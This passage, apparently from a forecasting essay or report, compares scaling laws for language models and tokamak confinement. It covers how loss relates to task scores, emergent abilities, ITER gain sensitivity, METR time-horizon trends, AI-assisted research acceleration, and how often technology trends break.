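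## From the fitted quantity to the outcome that matters

A scaling formula can predict loss or confinement time correctly and still lead to a bad forecast. Both quantities are proxies, since people who use a language model want correct answers and people who build a fusion machine want power. A forecast therefore needs a second relationship, from the proxy to the outcome, which can change with conditions just as the first one can. It can also be steep. If the outcome $y$ depends on the proxy $m$, then for small errors

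$$\frac{\delta y}{y} \approx s\,\frac{\delta m}{m}, \qquad s = \frac{d\ln y}{d\ln m}.$$

If the sensitivity $s$ is 10, a proxy forecast that is 1% too high makes the outcome forecast about 10% too high.

### How often task scores follow loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores on downstream tasks (tests of something users want, such as answering questions) improve predictably as loss falls. They reused results that Gadre and co-authors had published for models of several sizes, trained on several collections of text and tested on 46 tasks. Gadre's group had related the error rate $y$ to the loss $x$ with

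$$y = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma x},$$

so the error rate is close to $\epsilon$ when the loss is high and falls faster and faster as the loss improves.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, followed a smooth curve of this kind. The other 28 fell into five patterns:

| Pattern | Task score as the loss improves |
|---|---|
| Predictable (18 tasks) | Rises with little scatter |
| Inverse | Falls |
| Non-monotonic | Switches between rising and falling |
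| Noisy | Rises with large scatter |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or scatters too much to show a trend |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off |

An inverse trend may still be predictable if small models already show the decline. Non-monotonic and breakthrough tasks are harder to forecast because they contain structural breaks, so small models may show a clean trend in the wrong direction or no trend at all.

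The 39% figure is not a general success rate, because Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the tasks by eye, without formal criteria, and a task's pattern could depend on how researchers ran the test. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a study by Magnusson and co-authors, who used different prompts and model designs and sometimes a different number of answer choices. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, was non-monotonic in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in Magnusson's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a trend appeared in Gadre's results, where the range was wider. Some irregular patterns may therefore come from how the tasks were measured, although a forecaster with only one set of results would find it hard to tell which ones.

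The choice of validation text, the held-back text used to measure loss, also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, a collection of filtered web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. They measured each model's loss on C4 and on a collection of computer code. The table shows which training text appeared to give the better task score at equal loss.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
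|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | No difference | C4 |
| CoQA (answering questions in a conversation) | RedPajama | C4 |

The models and their task scores are the same in both columns. The reversal probably occurs because RedPajama contains code and C4 has very little. A model trained on C4 has to be better in other respects to reach the same loss on code, so its task scores look high for that loss.

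### What equal loss guarantees

There is a reply to these results: loss may be a reliable guide to ability as long as the training data stay the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this on more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. They related the loss on one set of text, $L_x$, to the loss on another, $L_y$, with

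$$L_y = K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y,$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. For downstream tasks, $L_y$ was the model's loss on the correct answer.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially, but changing the model's size, the length of text it could process at once or the learning rate made almost no difference. Even the basic design had little effect. The table compares Llama, which uses the transformer design of most language models, with Mamba, which uses a very different one. All six models had about 420 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens.

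| Training data | Design | Average loss on general text | Average loss on task answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

Two of the Llama models, one trained on C4 and the other on FineWeb-Edu (web pages chosen for their educational value), have the same loss on general text, 3.58, but their losses on task answers differ by 0.74. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, where the FineWeb-Edu model did far better. The C4 model was slightly better on two of the other four tasks. The Pile gave the lowest loss on general text, so a developer who chose training data by that loss would have picked it over FineWeb-Edu and got worse results on the tasks.

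This finding is compatible with the 28 irregular tasks. Suppose that the score on some task stays at chance until the loss falls to 2.2 and then jumps. Every model trained on the same data could follow that curve exactly, but we still couldn't predict the jump from the small models' scores.

In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues use the link between loss and ability to compare designs rather than predict scores. If two designs train on the same data, the one that reaches each loss with less compute should also reach each ability with less compute, even if nobody knows which abilities come with which loss. When Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for the normalisation layers, both designs fell on the same curve of task score against loss.

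The fixed-data condition excludes much of what developers change between models. They improve their training text, and some train deliberately for benchmarks. They also train models further after pretraining, the main stage of training on general text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training can shift task scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute.

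In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on general web text and by their scores on six difficult benchmarks. The correlation between the two kinds of ranking averaged only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Even with fixed data, the link may not extend to accuracy. Mamba's loss on the correct answers to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, followed the fitted curve, but its accuracy never beat random guessing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention that an unusual training method, which adds layers to the model as it trains, changed how loss translated into accuracy. Patel and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Hong Liu and co-authors, who found that models with nearly the same loss could differ substantially on downstream tasks.

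### The dispute over emergent abilities

Breakthrough tasks are the subject of a longer dispute. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that sudden jumps in performance may be a mirage caused by the choice of metric. Accuracy and exact match give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. According to the summary of their argument in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probability the model gives each correct token may improve smoothly the whole time.

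A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and that its errors are independent. It then gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

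Equal steps in the first column produce what looks like a breakthrough in the second. A forecaster could extrapolate $p$ instead, but a user who needs the complete answer still depends on $p^{10}$, which has a sensitivity of 10, so a forecast of $p$ that is 3% too high makes the forecast of the score 34% too high.

Some jumps remain when researchers use a smoother metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examines MMLU and C-Eval, a similar benchmark in Chinese, using two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Both metrics, like accuracy, began to show real improvement only after the pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

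The Brier score also improved somewhat before the threshold, but this did not mean that the models were learning the answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3\times 0.25^2 = 0.75.$$

A model that is completely certain of a randomly chosen option has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. It can halve that score to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. Before the threshold, the models did no better than that.

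These results led to another definition, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes. Under this definition, an ability is emergent if models with lower pretraining loss have it and models with higher loss do not. The definition uses loss instead of model size, but it does not make the threshold easier to predict.

The effect of the metric also differs between tasks. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tries a variant of the Brier score that does not rescale the model's probabilities to add up to one across the options. With this variant, performance on MMLU still stayed flat and then improved sharply. The sharp rise disappeared for arithmetic and Persian questions, but the variant was also less closely related to accuracy there. A smoother metric can therefore be easier to forecast but less useful for predicting the score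 that matters.

Chance in training can also produce jumps in performance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines models trained to add numbers, using the highest loss on any token of the answer as a continuous metric. Repeated training runs still fell into two groups instead of clustering around an average. If a developer trains only one model of each size, the size at which the breakthrough seems to occur may depend partly on luck. For such a task, it is more sensible to forecast a probability of success than a single score.

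### Methods for predicting task scores

Many forecasts of task scores take two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the middle step and related accuracy $Q$ directly to compute $C$:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}.$$

For multiple-choice tasks, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scored 0. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to $6\times10^{21}$ operations and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 1.96% of the true score, compared with 6.35% and 6.67% for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the difference to errors that build up over the two steps.

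In a separate comparison on twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's error averaged 4.72% and ranged from 0.55% on a set of science questions to 13.43% on a programming test. The fit used only models that scored at least five percentage points above guessing, so the formula cannot predict when a model will first make progress on a task. The formula also depends on the training data. Models trained only on C4 stayed close to chance on code and mathematics.

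Patel and colleagues used proxies closer to the task than general loss. They gave a model worked solutions written by stronger models and measured, for example, how often the next token of the solution was among the model's five most probable choices. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the right next step, so these measurements can improve before the task score does.

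They tested the method on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. From the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted scores on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 from compute. On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early scores with an R-squared above 0.9, but the loss curve overshot the final score by 9 points, while the new method missed it by 0.3.

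However, the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, its prediction was off by 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the loss curve. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because there was only one training run and one final score per benchmark.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces a chosen formula with a neural network trained on the histories of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Logistic (S-shaped) curves fitted to each task had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from using the history of task scores, and the rest came from using the model's probability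 for each token of the validation text instead of an average.

The network also produced ranges meant to contain 80% of future scores, and they contained 77.6%. Given two runs, it correctly predicted which would end up better 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves. The logistic curves' errors were about four times as large on model families outside the training data as on repeat runs of familiar models, and the network's advantage was greatest on those unfamiliar families.

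Hu and colleagues trained their network on 9,504 histories of task scores and gave it the start of every run it had to predict. A tokamak's designer has neither advantage, which may explain why their result differs from the tokamak case, where flexible models extrapolated badly to new machines. The network has been tested only on tasks where the model picks from fixed answers, and Patel and colleagues did not test tasks in which a model acts on its own over many steps.

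### How a confinement error grows into a gain error

For a tokamak, the relationship between confinement and fusion power is better understood but very steep. ITER is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power. A fifth of that, 100 megawatts, stays in the plasma and heats it, while neutrons carry the rest away. Another 50 megawatts of external heating brings the total heating to 150 megawatts, and the gain $Q$ is $500/50 = 10$.

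Now suppose that the true coefficient is 15% lower than the one in the confinement formula. ITPA20's prediction for ITER is below that of IPB98(y,2) by about this much. To keep producing 500 megawatts, the plasma must hold the same stored energy $W$. Since confinement time varies as $P^{-0.69}$,

$$W = \tau_E P \propto C P^{0.31},$$

and the heating must rise to

$$P = 150 \times 0.85^{-1/0.31} \approx 253\ \text{megawatts}.$$

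Fusion still supplies 100 megawatts of the heating, so external sources must supply the other 153 megawatts. The gain falls to $500/153$, or about 3.3. The extra heating worsens confinement further, so the confinement time ends up 41% shorter.

If $h$ is the true coefficient divided by the assumed one, the gain at fixed stored energy is

$$Q = \frac{500}{150\,h^{-1/0.31} - 100}.$$

| True coefficient relative to the formula | Total heating (megawatts) | External heating (megawatts) | Gain |
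|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 308 | 208 | 2.4 |
| 0.85 | 253 | 153 | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | 211 | 111 | 4.5 |
| 0.95 | 177 | 77 | 6.5 |
| 1.00 | 150 | 50 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 128 | 28 | 18 |
| 1.10 | 110 | 10 | 49 |

Near the planned gain of 10, the sensitivity is 9.7. Each 1% loss of confinement requires about 3.2% more total heating. External heating supplies a third of the total but has to provide all of the increase, so it must rise by almost 10%. Confinement 13% better than predicted would remove the need for external heating. In this calculation, the 95% interval of ±28% quoted for ITER's confinement time in the first section would correspond to gains from 1.5 upwards.

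The calculation ignores radiation, which also removes heat from the plasma. It also ignores any change of operating point, which ITER would have to make after a shortfall of this size. *The performance of improved H-modes at ASDEX Upgrade and projection to ITER* (Sips, Tardini and colleagues, 2006) gives the machine's maximum external heating as 73 megawatts. At fixed stored energy, ITER would need all of it if the true coefficient were just over 4% below the formula's.

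Operators could instead leave the external heating at 50 megawatts and accept less fusion power. Fusion power grows roughly as the square of stored energy. If $w$ is the stored energy as a fraction of the planned value, then

$$w = 0.85\left(\frac{100w^2+50}{150}\right)^{0.31}.$$

The solution is $w \approx 0.77$, which gives about 297 megawatts of fusion power and a gain of 5.9. The same 15% shortfall therefore leads to a gain of 3.3 or 5.9, depending on what the operators hold constant.

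Published projections for ITER also vary the operating point. Sips, Tardini and colleagues scaled temperature and density profiles measured in four ASDEX Upgrade plasmas to ITER's size, keeping the same H-factor (confinement time relative to IPB98(y,2)). The first row of the table is ITER's reference plan in their comparison.

| Plasma | Current (megaamperes) | H-factor | Fusion power (megawatts) | External heating (megawatts) | Gain |
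|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER reference plan | 15.0 | 1.00 | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| ASDEX Upgrade 17847 | 14.7 | 0.95 | 619 | 78 | 8.0 |
| ASDEX Upgrade 20449 | 14.2 | 1.40 | 1,070 | 0 | Unlimited |
| ASDEX Upgrade 17870 | 11.8 | 1.32 | 597 | 52 | 11.4 |
| ASDEX Upgrade 20448 | 9.7 | 1.44 | 360 | 55 | 6.5 |

With an H-factor of 0.95, the projected gain is 8.0, compared with 6.5 in the calculation at fixed stored energy. That plasma runs at a higher pressure than the reference plan and produces more fusion power, but it needs more external heating than ITER would have. The last plasma has the best H-factor but the lowest gain, because its current is about a third lower. The same slides reproduce 2003 simulations by Mukhovatov and co-authors, in which both gain and fusion power depended strongly on the H-factor when current was held at 15 megaamperes and external heating at 40 megawatts.

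A higher current can make up for poor confinement, as in the 2018 calculation of 500 megawatts at 16.5 megaamperes with an H-factor of 0.88. Under IPB98(y,2), if density rises in proportion to current, a 10% increase in both multiplies confinement time by $1.1^{0.93+0.41} \approx 1.14$, which almost exactly cancels the 12% shortfall. At the same magnetic field, however, the higher current also lowers the safety factor from about 3 to 2.7, which brings the plasma closer to instability.

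## Trends fitted to calendar time

The formulas in the earlier sections predict performance from inputs such as plasma current or training compute, but many technology forecasts use only the date. Trends fitted to dates can be very regular. The date only stands in for what people did over those years to improve the technology, such as spending more money, building larger machines and finding better methods, so the trend changes when they do something else.

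### How a power law becomes a trend in time

Suppose that performance follows a power law in several inputs, and that the input with exponent $\alpha_i$ grows exponentially at the rate $g_i$. Performance then also grows exponentially, at the rate

$$g_y = \alpha_1 g_1 + \alpha_2 g_2 + \cdots + \alpha_n g_n.$$

A trend fitted to dates estimates only the sum of the inputs' contributions, so it fails when any input starts to grow faster or slower, even if each input's exponent stays the same.

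In the corrected loss formula for language models, for example, the part of the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-0.178}$ when compute $C$ is divided optimally between model size and text. This part falls by 22% a year if compute quadruples every year, but by only 12% if compute doubles. The formula is right in both cases, but a forecaster who extended the faster trend after compute growth slowed would expect too much progress.

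### Fusion's triple product

The energy gain of a fusion plasma depends on its density, temperature and energy confinement time, as *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains in detail. Physicists compare machines using the product of these three quantities, called the triple product, $nT\tau_E$. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) compiles published results for many machines. The table gives some of its figures for tokamaks, in units of 10¹⁸ keV s/m³, where a kiloelectronvolt (keV) corresponds to about 11.6 million degrees.

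| Year | Tokamak | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 0.02 |
| 1974 | TFR | 1.3 |
| 1978 | Alcator A | 24 |
| 1984 | Alcator C | 120 |
| 1991 | JET | 610 |
| 1995 | TFTR | 790 |
| 2021 | JET | 220 |
| 2023 | JET | 140 |
| 2027 (projected) | SPARC | 6,200 |
| 2039 (projected) | ITER | 7,400 |

Between 1969 and 1995 the record rose by a factor of about 40,000, doubling every 20 months on average. No tokamak in the compilation has beaten the 1995 figure since. If the average rate had continued, a tokamak would have reached ITER's projected value in about 2000. Growth had already slowed before 1995, from doubling every 14 months until 1984 to doubling only about every four years after that.

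*Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024) says tokamak researchers were proud of a triple product that grew about as fast as the number of circuits on a computer chip. It gives a peak of 1,600 in the same units, reached on the Japanese tokamak JT-60 in about 2000. That is almost three times the highest value Wurzel and Hsu give for JT-60, but progress stops at about the same time in both accounts.

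The main reason was that the next generation of tokamaks was too expensive for any one country, so the major nations decided to build one together. Even then, they abandoned ITER's 1998 design, which had a major radius of 8.14 metres, because of its cost, according to *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021). The chip industry could sell a competitive product at every stage, but no tokamak has earned money to pay for its successor.

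Butt and colleagues found that the triple product rises roughly as the square of the plasma current. Ten more years at the average rate would have multiplied the triple product by 59, which would have required 7.7 times as much current. Without a stronger magnetic field, current rises only in proportion to the plasma's size, so the plasma's volume would have had to increase about 450-fold. SPARC relies on a stronger field instead of a larger plasma.

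The stall partly reflects a change of goals. JET's campaigns in 2021 and 2023 aimed at long pulses and preparing for ITER, not at breaking the triple-product record. The triple product is also an imperfect guide to energy gain. TFTR set its record with ions hotter than 40 keV, above the range in which a higher triple product reliably brings more gain. In 1997, JET achieved the highest gain of any tokamak, but it did not set a triple-product record. Outside tokamaks, the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses fuel with lasers, produced 1.5 times as much fusion energy in December 2022 as its lasers delivered, and over four times as much in 2025.

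*On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011) still listed the triple product alongside Moore's law as an example of exponential progress sixteen years after TFTR's record, although the triple product was no longer growing exponentially.

### METR's time horizon

For AI, the best-known trend against dates comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled people first attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length, $t$. METR then runs the model on every task several times and fits the probability of success with a logistic curve,

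$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The constant $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage rather than how long the model spends on it, since the model usually works several times faster than a person.

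METR then plots the logarithm of $h$ against each model's release date and fits a straight line. The first version, published in March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found a similar doubling time of 196 days for the whole period. Recent progress was much faster, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

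The table extends each rate by 24 months from the 5.3-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (original trend) | 11 times | 57 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 48 times | 255 hours |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 302 times | 1,600 hours |

The original trend extrapolates to tasks that take a person about a week and a half, and the newest trend to tasks that take most of a working year. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 28, although both come from the same kind of fit to overlapping data.

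Some of the apparent acceleration comes from METR's new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, making the trend line steeper. But most of the acceleration also appears with the old tasks, which gave a doubling time since 2024 of 109 days, far below 196. The 89-day figure is based on fewer than 11 leading models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

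*WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different benchmark and found a doubling time of 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. METR's estimate of 131 days, or 4.3 months, is within that interval. The two sources agree less well on the horizons themselves, with WeirdML estimating 14.5 hours for GPT-5 and METR estimating 3.6 hours. There was little sign of further acceleration in early 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at a 50% success rate and about on it at 80%.

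### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks so that the trend can continue when old ones wear out. Ho and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It estimates a capability $C_m$ for each model together with a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$ for each benchmark, so that the expected score is

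$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that combining so many tests leaves the combined score without a natural unit such as hours of human work. Only differences in points have meaning. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

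### Reasoning models and AI-assisted research

The faster growth since 2024 coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. No one could have predicted from earlier points on the trend how much this training would add. Part of its effect on the growth rate may be temporary, because developers could expand the training very quickly only while it used a small share of their compute.

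*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes earlier forecasts that new methods overturned. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could perform only tasks that a programmer could specify in advance, just before deep learning removed that requirement. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics. Erdil concludes that extrapolation works better for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level than for tasks it cannot yet do.

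AI can also speed up the research that produces the next model. The growth rate then depends on the level already reached, so a line fitted to past dates becomes too shallow. The most detailed outside study of this effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

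According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

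Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, so without the assistance it would have been about 1.2 times as fast. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

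Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) concluded in a July note that this implied more than twice the research output per person under every economic model it tried. For example, if output depends equally on code and on other work, and the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives $\sqrt{8}\approx2.8$ times the output. The conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose.

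### A forecast of a plateau

Growth that looks exponential may be the first half of an S-curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued growth. They fitted the horizons of 15 leading models with

$$h = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)}},$$

where $d$ is the release date and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. The inflection point, after which growth slows, came out as 6 June 2025, before the end of the data.

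An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR originally estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released that August, so the curve's ceiling was roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours on the same set of tasks, with a wide interval of 1.8 to 21 hours. METR had published that result in December 2025, but the 15 models did not include Opus 4.5, so the estimate for the first leading model after the end of the data was already above the projected ceiling. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

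The S-curve had fitted its own data closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. That comparison favoured the S-curve because Ge and colleagues had minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in logarithms. A 5-minute error is also much smaller than the measurement uncertainty. For example, the estimate for the last model in the data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 173 minutes, with an interval of 81 to 411.

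METR's objection to S-curves is that the early part contains almost no information about the ceiling. If $E$ is the value that the initial exponential would have reached, the S-curve gives

$$h = \frac{E}{1+E/\gamma}.$$

When $E$ is a tenth of the ceiling, the curve is only 9% below the exponential, a gap too small to detect in measurements that are uncertain by a factor of two. For the same reason, METR cannot use its own good exponential fit to rule out a ceiling ten times higher than the current horizon.

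Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two technologies, which multiplies an S-curve for base models by a second S-curve for the benefit of reasoning. This produced inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. METR's chart cannot be used to check the levelling off, because its last new model dates from May. Other measurements count against the forecast. In November 2026 *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch index, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. METR's study of Anthropic, which ran until late October, also found faster progress and no obvious bottleneck.

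The idea behind the two-part model still holds, even though its forecast failed. Ge and colleagues proved that the product of several S-curves can keep growing until the last one flattens. On this view, an exponential forecast assumes that new methods will keep arriving in time to replace exhausted ones. Ge and colleagues presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and asked others to test both curves on later data.

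### What the AI measurements leave uncertain

Equal steps on METR's chart may not represent equal gains in ability. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks, replacing the line with a flexible curve that can rise at different rates but never fall. In their fit, difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

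The flexible curve predicted held-out tasks better on all 12 of their measures. It mostly changed the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the generation around GPT-4. They do not dispute the exponential trend. Their direct estimates of ability, rescaled to fit the same chart, almost matched METR's original points, with an R-squared of 0.996. The finding matters more for future tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate for tasks longer than the present maximum of about 30 hours. The horizon could then jump or slow down even if ability kept growing as before.

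Forecasts would be better if they were based on causes such as compute instead of dates, but the public data are barely sufficient for this. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 AI systems, using records up to 12 August 2026, and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. None of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a METR horizon.

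The evidence also comes from very few sources, and METR alone supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). These measurements share tasks and methods, so an error in one may affect many others.

Costa compared the two versions of METR's test using seven systems measured on both. The logarithm of the new horizon rose 1.21 times as fast as that of the old one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old test corresponds to a factor of 2.3 on the new one. This change of scale alone would shorten the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 137, close to the 131 that METR obtained on the new test. Seven systems are too few for a precise conversion, and Costa calculates that about 31 would be needed to detect a 10% difference in slope reliably.

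### Forecasting growth that later breaks

Recognising an exponential trend can make a forecast worse if the trend then ends. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested this on language models in *Is Capability a Liability?*. They generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention made them peak and decline. Each model saw 60 steps of the rising phase, as unlabelled numbers, and predicted a range of values up to 210 steps ahead.

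They scored each forecast with the continuous ranked probability score,

$$\int \bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the result will be at most $z$, $y$ is the actual result, and the bracketed term is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the penalty keeps growing as a forecast puts more probability far from the result. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's score on the Epoch index and the accuracy of its forecasts. A negative number means that more capable models did worse.

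| Series | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 |
| Linear growth with sudden drops | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

The linear series shows that sudden drops alone do not cause the problem. More capable models recognised the exponential growth sooner and raised the upper end of their ranges to follow it, while the lower end barely moved. When growth stopped, the upper end was far above the result. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and inflation series because their trends had broken, which could exaggerate the effect. The measles data do not have this selection bias, since they include every usable season from 1928 to 1962. More capable models predicted measles better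 two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64.

Scoring forecasts on a yes-or-no question can hide the failure. If the question is only whether cases will exceed 1,000, a wrong forecast of 2 million scores the same as a wrong forecast of 2,000 made with the same confidence. In a separate test based on a strategy game, more capable models did better on long-range yes-or-no questions but worse when they had to forecast the full range of values.

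Adding the warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" did not remove the effect. Naming the country and start date reversed it for COVID-19 but left it unchanged for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 separate checks. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but then followed the trend to a median forecast about seven million times too high.

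### How often technology trends break

Hindcasts give a more general idea of how far such forecasts miss. A hindcast fits a trend to the early part of a historical record and predicts the rest. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so that each year adds the average change plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation $K$, a forecast $\tau$ years ahead from $m$ annual changes has a typical error of

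$$K\sqrt{\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}}.$$

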